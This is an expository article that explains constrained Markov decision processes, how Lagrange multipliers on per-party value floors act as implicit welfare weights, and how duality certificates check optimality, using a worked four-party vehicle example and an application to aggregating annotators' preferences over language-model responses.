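# Constraint multipliers as implicit welfare weights in constrained Markov decision processes

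## One policy with a guaranteed minimum for each party

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models sequential decisions in which a decision-maker maximises one expected return while keeping others above or below stated limits. Typical applications come from engineering. For example, a network operator may want to carry as much traffic as possible while keeping the average delay under a cap. The model also applies when one course of action affects several people or groups and the designer wants to guarantee each a minimum expected return.

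Solving a CMDP yields a policy and a Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, for each constraint. When a constraint guarantees a party a minimum, its multiplier is the amount of the objective lost per unit increase in that minimum, for a small increase. Under certain conditions, the multiplier is also an addition to that party's weight in a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. It is then an implicit welfare weight, meaning that an observer infers it from a decision or its constraints rather than the decision-maker declaring it.

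In *The Linear Programming Approach*, Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre trace the use of linear programming for Markov decisions to work by De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne in the early 1960s. The standard treatment of the constrained case is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives.

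### States, actions and parties

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a CMDP without the limits. At every step, the process is in one of a finite number of states, and the decision-maker picks one of the actions available there. The current state s and the action a determine the probability P(s′|s,a) of each possible next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy draws the action from a probability distribution that depends on the state. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2006) defines the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so that a unit of reward one step from now is worth γ units today.

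Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, describe the version with several people. All of them live with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but each party i has its own reward function r_i(s,a), which records how much that party gains when the decision-maker takes action a in state s. Party i's value under a policy is its expected discounted return, scaled by 1 − γ:

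V_i = (1 − γ) · E[ r_i(s₀,a₀) + γ r_i(s₁,a₁) + γ² r_i(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The scaling turns a sum over infinitely many steps into a per-step average, so a party that receives 5 at every step has a value of 5.

A small example with invented numbers shows the definitions at work. One vehicle affects four parties, A to D. It starts at a Depot, where it can Stay or Go to a Far site, and at the Far site it can Return or Remain. Every move succeeds with certainty, and the discount factor is 1/2. The rewards per step are:

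| Party | Stay | Go | Return | Remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

A gains when the vehicle is at the Depot or on its way back, B gains when it travels in either direction, and C gains only when it remains at the Far site. D gains from every action except Go, and gains most from Remain.

### From policies to shares of time

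A policy's value is easier to compute from its occupancy measure than by following the policy step by step. The occupancy measure x(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. With γ = 1/2, step 0 has weight 1/2, step 1 has weight 1/4, step 2 has weight 1/8, and so on. If the vehicle always goes out and comes straight back, it takes Go at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, with total weight 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, and Return has the remaining 1/3.

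A party collects r_i(s,a) each time the pair (s,a) occurs, so adding up its rewards over time gives the same total as adding them up over pairs, each pair counted by its share:

V_i = Σ x(s,a) · r_i(s,a), summed over all states and actions

This expression is linear in x, so averaging two sets of shares also averages each party's two values. Under Go and Return, A gets 12 × 1/3 = 4 and B gets 6 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 6. The example's deterministic policies have the following values.

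| Policy | Share of Stay | Go | Return | Remain | V_A | V_B | V_C | V_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Go and Return | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Go and Remain | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Two choices in each of two states give four deterministic policies. Two of them behave identically, because a vehicle that always stays at the Depot never reaches the Far site, the only place where those two policies differ.

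Not every set of shares is attainable, since the vehicle cannot spend time at the Far site without first going there. The flow equations express this. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, then for every state

Σₐ x(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′), the last sum running over all pairs (s′,a′)

On the left is the total share of time in s. On the right is the part due to starting there, plus the discounted inflow from every pair that can lead there. Dolgov and Durfee read the equations as conservation of flow through each state. Writing each action's name for its share, the example has two:

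Stay + Go = 1/2 + 1/2 · (Stay + Return)

Return + Remain = 1/2 · (Go + Remain)

Adding them up gives Stay + Go + Return + Remain = 1, as it should.

The non-negative solutions of the flow equations are exactly the shares that policies can produce. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof. Any policy with shares x, even one that depends on the whole history, has a memoryless counterpart that chooses action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the total share of s. With these action probabilities fixed, the flow equations are a linear system for the share of each state, which has exactly one solution when γ < 1. Both policies' shares satisfy it, so they are equal. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy the flow equations are the shares of the policy obtained by the same division. A designer can therefore search over x for the best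 solution and then convert it into a policy.

The occupancy measures satisfy finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and their shares sum to 1, so they form a polytope, which is a bounded region with flat sides, like a polygon in any number of dimensions. Its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves in both directions. Suppose a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were a blend of two others. Shares cannot be negative, so both of the others must be zero wherever the deterministic policy's measure is zero. Their policies therefore take the same actions in every state they visit, which makes the two measures the same point. Conversely, every corner is the unique best point for some reward function, and every MDP has a deterministic policy among its best, so the corner must come from a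 deterministic policy.

In the example, four shares subject to two independent equations leave two dimensions, and the polytope is a triangle. The parties' values are linear in the shares, so they form a polytope too. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show this for discounted problems in which the process can start in any state, in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, and Luo and Pappas (2026) show it for long-run averages, in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. Luo and Pappas add that a corner of the occupancy polytope need not remain a corner in the space of values. In the example all three corners remain corners, because each is the best policy for at least one party.

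### Weights or floors

Every policy thus yields a list of values, one per party. A social welfare function ranks policies by turning each list into a single number. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the choice of welfare function from the statistical problem of learning what each party wants, and treats that choice as normative, even when the weights are equal. The simplest welfare function is a weighted sum, w_A V_A + w_B V_B + w_C V_C + w_D V_D. Because value is linear in reward, this sum equals the value of the combined reward Σ w_i r_i, so maximising it is an ordinary single-objective MDP.

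Pareto optimality is a weaker test than any welfare function. A policy passes if no other policy gives some party more and no party less. Any policy that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights passes, because an alternative that helped one party and hurt none would have a higher sum. In the example, with weights of 16, 24, 7 and 16 for A to D, each of the three corners scores 224, and so does every mixture of them. Every attainable policy is therefore Pareto optimal, and someone has to decide between the parties' conflicting interests.

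A well-known weakness of choosing a policy by weights is that the choice depends on the scale of each person's rewards. Alamdari and colleagues point out that, under a plain sum, doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total, although it doesn't change what that person prefers. In the example, equal weights give totals of 14 for always Stay, 11 for Go and Return, and 17 for Go and Remain, so the vehicle goes out and remains. Doubling A's rewards changes the totals to 24, 15 and 17, so the vehicle never leaves the Depot. Li and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an objective on a much larger scale dominates the sum even with a small weight.

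The designer can instead guarantee each party a minimum value. Party i's minimum is its floor, b_i, and a policy is feasible if V_i ≥ b_i for every party. The designer maximises some remaining objective over the feasible policies. Rescaling rewards then need not change the policy, because a policy that maximises A's value also maximises twice A's value, and if B's rewards double, the designer can double B's floor and get the same policy as before. A floor guarantees only the expected return from the stated starting point, so a party can still fare badly in a particular run. The starting point also matters more than in an unconstrained MDP, where one policy is best from every state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the best probability of staying put is (2β − 1)/β when the process begins in the left-hand state with probability β above 1/2, so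 the best policy changes with β.

Floors may also be easier to set by hand than penalty coefficients, as *Position* (2025) argues for constraints in deep learning generally. A penalty coefficient fixes a rate of exchange between objectives, but finding out what levels result often takes a full training run per guess. In the paper's example of tuning a network's density (roughly, the fraction of its parameters still in use), two starting coefficients gave 25% and 85%, and reaching the intended 50% took five further rounds of bisection. With a constraint, the level could have been set to 50% directly. Coefficients also transfer poorly between problems. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares the two approaches for heating and cooling buildings. In one test, a controller with a penalty weight of 10,000 on discomfort came within 0.2% of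 one with a hard comfort constraint, but on 48 unseen buildings the same weight did 3.9% worse.

Floors are still hard to choose. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) favours constraints but acknowledges that intuition alone may not supply a sensible threshold. It cites earlier work that had to train an unconstrained system first to find a realistic range of values. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the choice of thresholds among its limitations and warns that one unattainable constraint can stall progress on the others. A person can also set a floor of "at least 3 for B" without being asked how much the other parties would lose to meet it, and may not know.

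For a given set of floors, the multipliers show how much of the objective is given up for the last unit of each guarantee, and which weights would have led a designer to the same outcome. The heating study estimated such a tradeoff from a finite difference between runs, so its figure is only an average over a range of weights. Tolerating one more unit of discomfort saved about 0.15 units of cost. The metric used to score the controllers counted that unit of discomfort as 0.6 units of cost, roughly four times as much, so enforcing comfort was worthwhile. If the metric had given discomfort a weight below the estimated tradeoff, a penalty with the metric's own weight would have been better than a constraint. The same arithmetic applies when the guarantees are for parties, but there is no counterpart to the 0.6 because no agreed metric sets what a unit for B is worth in units for A.

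### The task in the example

Suppose the designer cares directly only about A and protects the others with floors of 3 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D:

maximise V_A subject to V_B ≥ 3, V_C ≥ 2, V_D ≥ 3

Each floor adds a linear inequality on the shares x, which cuts off part of the triangle and leaves a region that still has straight sides. Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, lists this as an advantage of working with occupancy measures, since dynamic programming, the traditional method, handles limits on secondary costs awkwardly or not at all.

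Every point of the triangle is a mixture of its corners. Let p be the proportion of always Stay, q that of Go and Return and r that of Go and Remain, none of them negative and p + q + r = 1. Reading down the columns of values gives

V_A = 10p + 4q

V_B = 6q + 3r

V_C = 8r

V_D = 4p + q + 6r

Always Stay is best for A but gives B and C nothing. Go and Return gives B plenty but misses the floors for C and D. Go and Remain meets all three floors, B's exactly, but gives A zero. The only feasible deterministic policy is therefore the worst possible one for A, whose value the designer wants to maximise.

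Mixtures do much better. With p = q = r = 1/3, the values are 4⅔ for A, 3 for B, 2⅔ for C and 3⅔ for D, so this mixture is feasible. The shares of Stay, Go, Return and Remain are 6/18, 7/18, 2/18 and 3/18. Dividing each share by the total for its state gives a policy the vehicle can follow, which chooses Stay with probability 6/13 at the Depot and Return with probability 2/5 at the Far site. B receives exactly its minimum, but C and D receive more than theirs, which leaves room to raise A's value further.

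## Solving for the policy and the multipliers

Finding the best feasible policy is a linear programme, meaning that it maximises a linear function of some unknown numbers subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the shares x(s,a). The constraints are the flow equations, one per state, and one row per floor:

maximise Σ x(s,a) · Σᵢ w_i r_i(s,a)

subject to

Σₐ x(s,a) − γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) = (1 − γ) μ(s), for every state s

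Σ x(s,a) r_i(s,a) ≥ b_i, for every floor

x(s,a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

The base weights w_i come from the designer's stated objective. In the example they are 1 for A and 0 for everyone else, so the programme is:

maximise 10 Stay + 12 Return

subject to

Stay + Go − ½ (Stay + Return) = ½

Return + Remain − ½ (Go + Remain) = 0

6 Go + 6 Return ≥ 3 (B's floor)

16 Remain ≥ 2 (C's floor)

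4 Stay + 3 Return + 12 Remain ≥ 3 (D's floor)

with all four shares non-negative.

This programme is small enough to solve by hand. Replacing p by 1 − q − r in the formula for A's value gives V_A = 10 − 6q − 10r. Since V_B = 6q + 3r and V_C = 8r, this is the same as

V_A = 10 − V_B − ⅞ V_C

The equation holds for every policy the vehicle can follow. For example, Go and Return gives 10 − 6 − 0 = 4. A therefore does best when B and C receive exactly their floors, which gives A 10 − 3 − 1.75 = 5.25. The mixture that achieves this has p = 3/8, q = 3/8 and r = 1/4, and its shares of Stay, Go, Return and Remain are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Dividing each share by the total for its state gives the best policy, which chooses each action with probability 1/2 at both the Depot and the Far site. D receives 3.375, which is above its floor of 3.

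The coefficients 1 and ⅞ are the multipliers of B's and C's floors. Giving B an extra unit takes one unit from A, and giving C an extra unit takes ⅞ of a unit from A. D's multiplier is 0, because raising D's floor slightly would change nothing. A problem with thousands of states rarely has such a simple equation, but solving a second linear programme gives the coefficients in every case.

### Deriving the dual

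Every linear programme (the primal) has a dual with one variable for each primal constraint. Here the dual has a variable v(s) for each state's flow equation and a multiplier λ_i for each floor.

The derivation looks for an upper limit on what any feasible policy can achieve. Take any feasible shares x, any numbers v(s), and any multipliers λ_i that are not negative. Add two terms to the objective:

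Σᵢ λ_i (V_i − b_i)

Σₛ v(s) · [(1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) − Σₐ x(s,a)]

The floor term is nonnegative because every floor holds and every multiplier is nonnegative. The flow term is zero because x satisfies the flow equations. The new total is therefore at least as large as the objective.

Now collect everything that multiplies a given share x(s,a). The share earns the objective's reward and λ_i times each r_i. It counts once as time spent in s, which costs v(s), and it sends a discounted flow γP(s′|s,a) into each next state, which earns v(s′) per unit. Writing R(s,a) for the combined reward Σ w_i r_i(s,a) + Σ λ_i r_i(s,a), the total becomes

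(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s) − Σᵢ λ_i b_i + Σ x(s,a) · [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s)]

If the square bracket is zero or negative for every state and action, the last sum cannot add anything, and the first two terms alone are an upper limit on the objective. They do not involve x at all. The dual programme chooses v and λ to make this limit as low as possible:

minimise (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s) − Σᵢ λ_i b_i

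subject to

v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), for every state and action

λ_i ≥ 0, for every floor

The multipliers must be non-negative because a negative one would penalize a surplus above the floor, and the limit would no longer hold. The v(s) can have either sign because they multiply equations.

### With the multipliers fixed

Suppose someone fixes the multipliers and minimises over v alone. The term Σ λ_i b_i is then a constant. What remains is the standard linear programme for an ordinary MDP with reward R = Σ w_i r_i + Σ λ_i r_i, and its solution is that MDP's value function, the best total discounted reward available from each state. To see why, apply the inequality for v(s) repeatedly along the path of any policy. The value v(s) is at least the reward now plus γ times the next state's v, which is at least the next reward plus γ times the v after that, and so on. So v(s) is at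 least the total discounted reward of every policy. The lowest v that qualifies satisfies the Bellman equation, in which each state's value equals the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value:

v(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)]

In *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, De Cooman and Suykens (2024) derive the same pair of programmes and interpret the multipliers as automatic adjustments to the reward. Actions that help meet a tight floor receive a bonus, and floors that are exceeded do not change the reward.

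With multipliers of 1 for B, ⅞ for C and 0 for D, the example's state values are 20 at the Depot and 28 at the Far site:

| Action | A's reward | 1 × B's reward | ⅞ × C's reward | Combined reward | Half of next state's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Go | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Return | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Remain | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

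The vehicle starts at the Depot, so the dual objective is ½ × 20 − 1 × 3 − ⅞ × 2 = 10 − 3 − 1.75 = 5.25, the same as A's value under the coin-tossing policy. The two actions tie in each state, so the Bellman equation alone does not determine the coin-tossing policy.

Any other choice of non-negative multipliers also gives a valid limit, usually a looser one. With all multipliers at zero, the limit is 10, A's value if the vehicle never leaves the Depot. Another choice comes from the weights of 16, 24, 7 and 16, under which every policy scored 224. Dividing the weights and the score by A's weight of 16 gives multipliers of 1½, 7/16 and 1, and a limit of 14 − 4.5 − 0.875 − 3 = 5.625. This exceeds 5.25 by 0.375, which is D's surplus above its floor multiplied by D's multiplier of 1.

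### Strong duality and complementary slackness

The derivation proves weak duality, meaning that no feasible policy can score higher than the value of any dual solution. Strong duality adds that if a linear programme has an optimal solution, so does its dual, and the two optimal values are equal. The best multipliers therefore give an upper bound equal to the best feasible policy's score.

Equality also restricts which variables can be positive. The derivation lost value in two places, through surpluses above the floors and through negative square brackets. When primal and dual values agree, both losses must be zero, term by term:

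λ_i · (V_i − b_i) = 0, for every floor

x(s,a) · [v(s) − R(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)] = 0, for every state and action

Complementary slackness means that a slack floor has a multiplier of zero and that an optimal policy uses only actions that are best for the combined reward. A binding floor can also have a multiplier of zero.

Complementary slackness also gives a way of finding the multipliers once the best policy is known. In the example D's floor is slack, so λ_D = 0. All four shares are positive, so all four Bellman inequalities are equations:

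v(Depot) = 10 + ½ v(Depot)

v(Depot) = 6 λ_B + ½ v(Far)

v(Far) = 12 + 6 λ_B + ½ v(Depot)

v(Far) = 16 λ_C + ½ v(Far)

The Stay equation gives v(Depot) = 20. Substituting this into the equations for Go and Return gives λ_B = 1 and v(Far) = 28, and the Remain equation then gives λ_C = 28/32 = ⅞. The four equations have no other solution, so the multipliers are unique.

For general convex problems, textbooks usually add a requirement called Slater's condition, which here would mean that some policy gives every party strictly more than its floor. Without it, a finite multiplier may not exist. For example, the maximum of y subject to y² ≤ c is √c, which has infinite slope at c = 0, so no finite multiplier describes the gain from relaxing the limit. This cannot happen in a linear programme, because its optimal value, as a function of the floors, consists of finitely many linear pieces, each with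 a finite slope.

Farkas' lemma turns this into a proof. It states that a finite system of linear inequalities has either a solution or a refutation, meaning a weighted combination of its rows, with non-negative weights on the inequalities, that reduces to a contradiction. If we add to the example's constraints the requirement that A receive more than 5.25 by some small amount, the system has no solution, so it has a refutation. A's row must have a positive weight in it, because the other rows are consistent among themselves, and dividing through by that weight gives values for v and λ that limit A to less than the amount required. Dual solutions therefore come as close to 5.25 as we like, and because a linear programme attains its best value whenever that value is finite, some dual solution has value exactly 5.25. The argument needs at least one feasible policy, because the dual has no minimum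 when no policy can meet the floors, but it doesn't need a policy that exceeds them. For instance, if C's floor of 8 were the only floor, Go and Remain would be the only feasible policy and no policy could give C more, yet 5/4 would be a valid multiplier.

### Beyond finite tables

Linear programmes of this size need a finite list of states and actions. Many problems have continuous ones, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and designers then usually search over policies directly. The problem is not convex in a policy's action probabilities, even in the example. Suppose the policy "always Stay" would choose Return at the Far site. Averaging its action probabilities with those of "Go and Return" gives a policy that chooses Stay or Go with equal probability at the Depot and always chooses Return at the Far site. A receives 6.4 from this policy, but the average of what A receives from the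 original two, 10 and 4, is 7.

Lagrange multipliers can fail on problems that are not convex. The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives the simple example of maximising x subject to √x = 2. The answer is 4, but for any multiplier the combined objective grows without limit as x increases. The method works if the same constraint is written as x² = 16. Whether multipliers solve a problem can therefore depend on how the problem is formulated.

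*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best constrained value of a sequential problem equals the minimum over multipliers of the best unconstrained weighted value minus the sum of each floor times its multiplier. This is the same dual as in the finite case. The theorem covers discounted returns with compact (closed and bounded) sets of states and actions. It assumes that every reward function is bounded and that Slater's condition holds, and it allows all randomised policies that depend on the current state.

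The proof first shows that the optimal value P(b) is a concave function of the floors b. Given two sets of floors and the best policy for each, some policy has the average of the two occupancy measures, because these measures form a convex set here too. That policy meets the averaged floors and scores the average of the two optima. The best policy for the averaged floors does at least as well, so P is concave, and a standard theorem then gives a zero duality gap. Slater's condition is needed again here because with infinitely many states P may have infinitely many flat pieces. The example satisfies it, since mixing the three corners in proportions 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 gives 3⅜ for B, 3 for C and 3⅝ for D.

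The policy is usually represented by a neural network, which cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues call a family of networks ε-universal if, for every policy, some network in the family has action probabilities that differ from the policy's by a total of at most ε in every state. They show that the occupancy measures of the policy and that network then differ by a total of at most ε/(1 − γ), and conclude that using a good enough network loses almost nothing. How good the network must be depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2, so a 1% error in the policy guarantees little about the outcome. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to compute the solution. Evaluating the dual for even one set of multipliers requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which learning methods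 only approximate.

### Reading a solver's output

Software and papers that report multipliers use conflicting conventions, including in how they name the programmes. De Cooman and Suykens call the programme over value functions the primal and the programme over shares the dual, and they note that Altman's book does the reverse.

The sign a solver reports for a multiplier depends on how the user enters the problem. Raising a floor lowers the objective, so the derivative of P(b) with respect to b_i is −λ_i. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* uses caps, and loosening a cap raises the objective, so the derivative there is +λ. A solver that reports the derivative of the optimum with respect to the right-hand side will return −1, −⅞ and 0 for the example. If the solver only minimises, and the user asks for the minimum of −V_A while keeping the row V_B ≥ 3, it will return +1 for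 B. If the user also flips the row to −V_B ≤ −3, it will return −1 again. The safest test is to change a floor and solve again. Raising B's floor from 3 to 3.1 lowers A's best value from 5.25 to 5.15, so B's multiplier is 1 whatever sign the solver printed.

Scaling mistakes are harder to notice. Paternain and colleagues, like much of the literature, measure total discounted return, which is V_i/(1 − γ) in the notation used here. Converting both the objective and the floors to total returns doesn't affect the multipliers. In the example, the floors become 6, 4 and 6 and A's best value becomes 10.5, but the multipliers are still 1, ⅞ and 0. If only the objective is converted, the first two multipliers double to 2 and 1¾, and with γ = 0.99 they would be a hundred times too large. A floor in the wrong unit is worse, because it changes the policy. Entering B's floor of 3 as a total return guarantees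 B an average of only 1.5 per step. Both *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* and De Cooman and Suykens state their thresholds as total returns and multiply them by 1 − γ before comparing them with shares.

### Checking the answer without trusting the solver

A party that receives only its minimum may want proof that the designer's policy is optimal, and the output of the designer's software is weak evidence. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) list four sources of error in software for analysing Markov decision processes: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, floating-point rounding, and faults in outside components such as commercial linear programming solvers. They propose that the software accompany its answer with a certificate, a short proof that a much simpler program can check.

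Duality supplies one here. The designer publishes the shares x, the multipliers λ and the state values v. The checker confirms that

- the shares are non-negative and satisfy the flow equations and the floors
- the multipliers are non-negative, and each v(s) is at least R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every action
- the primal and dual objectives are equal

Checking the vehicle's solution requires no optimisation. It means verifying two flow equations, three floors, four Bellman inequalities and a few sign conditions, then confirming that the primal and dual values are both 5.25. Because the values match, weak duality guarantees that no policy meeting the floors can do better and that the multipliers are optimal too. The check does not show whether the rewards and transition probabilities describe the world correctly.

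The arithmetic should use exact fractions. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers such as 1/3, so an equation that holds exactly can appear to fail in the last digit, and a slight violation can pass unnoticed. Solvers that round can still give useful certificates, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid limit once the designer recomputes v exactly. If a solver returned 0.9 for C instead of ⅞, the recomputed state values would be 20.4 and 28.8, and the limit would be 10.2 − 3 − 1.8 = 5.4. This would prove that the policy is within 0.15 of the best.

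Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, develop certificates for questions with several requirements, such as whether some policy can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 while keeping the probability of an error below 0.2. When the answer is yes, the certificate gives the expected frequency of each state and action, the counterpart of x. They point out that a policy alone is harder to check, because the checker would first have to compute the probabilities it leads to. When the answer is no, the certificate has one number per state and one non-negative weight per requirement, and it shows that no policy's weighted sum reaches the weighted sum of the requirements. Linear programming finds both kinds of certificate in polynomial time.

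Their results cover probabilities of reaching or avoiding states and long-run averages, but discounted floors lead to linear conditions of the same form. In the example, A cannot have 5.3 with the other floors unchanged. With weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and ⅞ for C, no policy has a weighted sum above 10, but the requirements add up to 5.3 + 3 + 1.75 = 10.05. These weights are the designer's base weight and the multipliers.

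Certificates of this kind are also practical. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends them to requirements on infinite runs, such as returning to a state again and again. The paper's tool stores probabilities as fractions, computes the certificates with an exact algorithm and checks them in exact arithmetic. On 165 test cases, issuing a certificate at most doubled the running time for many queries, though a few took far longer. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote a checker and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Their certificates cover one objective at a time and use Bellman inequalities like those in the dual, which also has a single reward once the multipliers are fixed.

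## Converting multipliers into welfare weights

With weights of 1 for A, 1 for B and ⅞ for C, the highest weighted sum any policy can achieve is 10, and the vehicle's best policy under the floors achieves it. More generally, in every CMDP whose floors some policy can meet, a policy that maximises Σ w_i V_i subject to the floors also maximises Σ (w_i + λ_i) V_i over all policies, including those that violate the floors. Party i's effective weight is w_i + λ_i.

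### Proof of the identity

By strong duality, the best constrained score P(b) equals the lowest value of the dual. Fixing the multipliers leaves an ordinary MDP, here with reward Σ (w_i + λ_i) r_i. Therefore

P(b) = (highest Σ (w_i + λ_i) V_i of any policy) − Σ λ_i b_i

Let V_i* be what party i receives under a policy that is optimal subject to the floors. Its score Σ w_i V_i* is P(b). By complementary slackness, λ_i V_i* = λ_i b_i for every party. Adding the two gives

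Σ (w_i + λ_i) V_i* = P(b) + Σ λ_i b_i

By the first equation, the right-hand side is the highest weighted sum any policy can reach, so the constrained policy reaches it. Other policies may reach the same sum, so the weights alone may not determine the constrained policy.

The converse also holds. If a policy maximises Σ (w_i + λ_i) V_i for some non-negative numbers λ_i, it also maximises Σ w_i V_i when each party's floor is set at exactly what that policy gives it. Any other policy that meets these floors has Σ λ_i V_i at least as large. Since its Σ (w_i + λ_i) V_i cannot be larger, its Σ w_i V_i cannot be larger either. One designer may therefore start from unequal weights and another from equal weights plus a floor, and both may choose the same policy, so someone who sees only the policy cannot tell which approach was used.

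### The same identity for preferences over AI responses

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for an AI model that must choose between two options, such as two responses to a question, on behalf of people who disagree. Each option has a list of numerical features. Person n's utility for an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's own coefficient, and θ_n is the list of these coefficients. The model also has coefficients, which determine the probability that it picks one option over the other.

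Person n's welfare is the expected utility gained from the model's choices compared with tossing a coin between the two options. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise a model by a vector ψ, its impact. For each question, they multiply the difference between the two options' features by p − 1/2, where p is the model's probability of choosing the first option. The average over all questions is ψ. Person n's welfare is then θ_n · ψ, which is linear in ψ. With finitely many questions, the attainable impacts, together with their limits, form a polytope.

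Their Theorem 4 concerns a designer who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare subject to requirements of the form γ_n · ψ ≥ c_n, where γ_n is any vector and c_n any threshold. If at least one impact meets all the requirements, an optimal impact exists. There are also multipliers η_n ≥ 0 such that this impact maximises

(Σ w_n θ_n + Σ η_n γ_n) · ψ

over the whole polytope, and η_n is zero wherever a requirement is slack. The best attainable welfare depends on the thresholds as P(b) does on the floors: it is concave, and its slope with respect to c_n, where it has one, is −η_n.

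Corollary 2 applies the theorem to welfare floors. Setting γ_n = θ_n and c_n = b_n turns each requirement into a minimum for one person's welfare, and the formula becomes a weighted sum with weights w_n + η_n. The proof uses linear programming duality, so it needs no Slater condition. The suggested floors include 0, which ensures that nobody does worse than with a coin toss, and one that lets each person lose at most a fixed fraction of the most that person could gain.

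Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the extra weight as positive exactly for people who would fall below their floor without protection. This is accurate if one removes only that person's floor, but it can fail if one removes all the floors together. In the vehicle example, suppose the designer maximises A's value with floors of 4 for C and 4.5 for D. With no floors, the vehicle always stays at the Depot and D gets 4, which is below D's floor. C's floor requires putting half of the mixture on Go and Remain, which gives D 5. D's floor is then slack, so D's extra weight is zero.

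This setting is linear social choice, not a CMDP. It has no states, and the answer to one question does not affect which question comes next. The argument carries over to CMDPs because the proof requires only that the attainable points form a polytope and that each party's welfare is linear on it. Both hold for occupancy measures, with x(s,a) in place of ψ and the rewards r_i(s,a) in place of θ_n. However, a model reaches the boundary of the impact polytope only in the limit as its coefficients grow without bound, whereas the vehicle can follow a policy at a corner exactly.

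Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested floors on real preferences over language-model responses. Their source was the Community Alignment dataset, with more than 200,000 pairwise judgements from over 3,000 annotators in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, reduced each response to 15 features and estimated every annotator's coefficients separately. They then compared several ways of combining the preferences:

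- the best weighted sum with no floors
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, which pools all the judgements and ignores who made them
- a lottery that follows the preferences of a randomly drawn annotator
- the best weighted sum subject to a common floor, at three different levels

Under each of the first three, some annotators did worse than they would have with a coin toss. With floors, no annotator fell below the chosen level. Mean welfare fell further as the floor tightened, and the loss came from a small number of annotators whose floors were binding. The paper's text does not give the size of this loss or the values of the multipliers, so the experiment confirms the direction of the trade-off but does not show how large the effective weights became.

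The floors also apply to estimated welfare, and the estimates are rough. Annotators supplied an average of about 57 comparisons each. Coefficients fitted on part of an annotator's comparisons predicted the rest correctly 74.5% of the time. An annotator whose estimated welfare is exactly at the floor may well be below it in reality.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if society's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite this theorem to justify their objective, but it does not determine the values of the weights.

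Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that welfare weights can arise without anyone choosing them. In a competitive equilibrium, each consumer buys the best bundle they can afford, and the resulting allocation also maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. Each consumer's weight is the reciprocal of their marginal utility of income, so a rich consumer, who gains little from an extra pound, has a large weight. Floors work similarly, because the designer sets a guarantee and solving the problem determines the weight.

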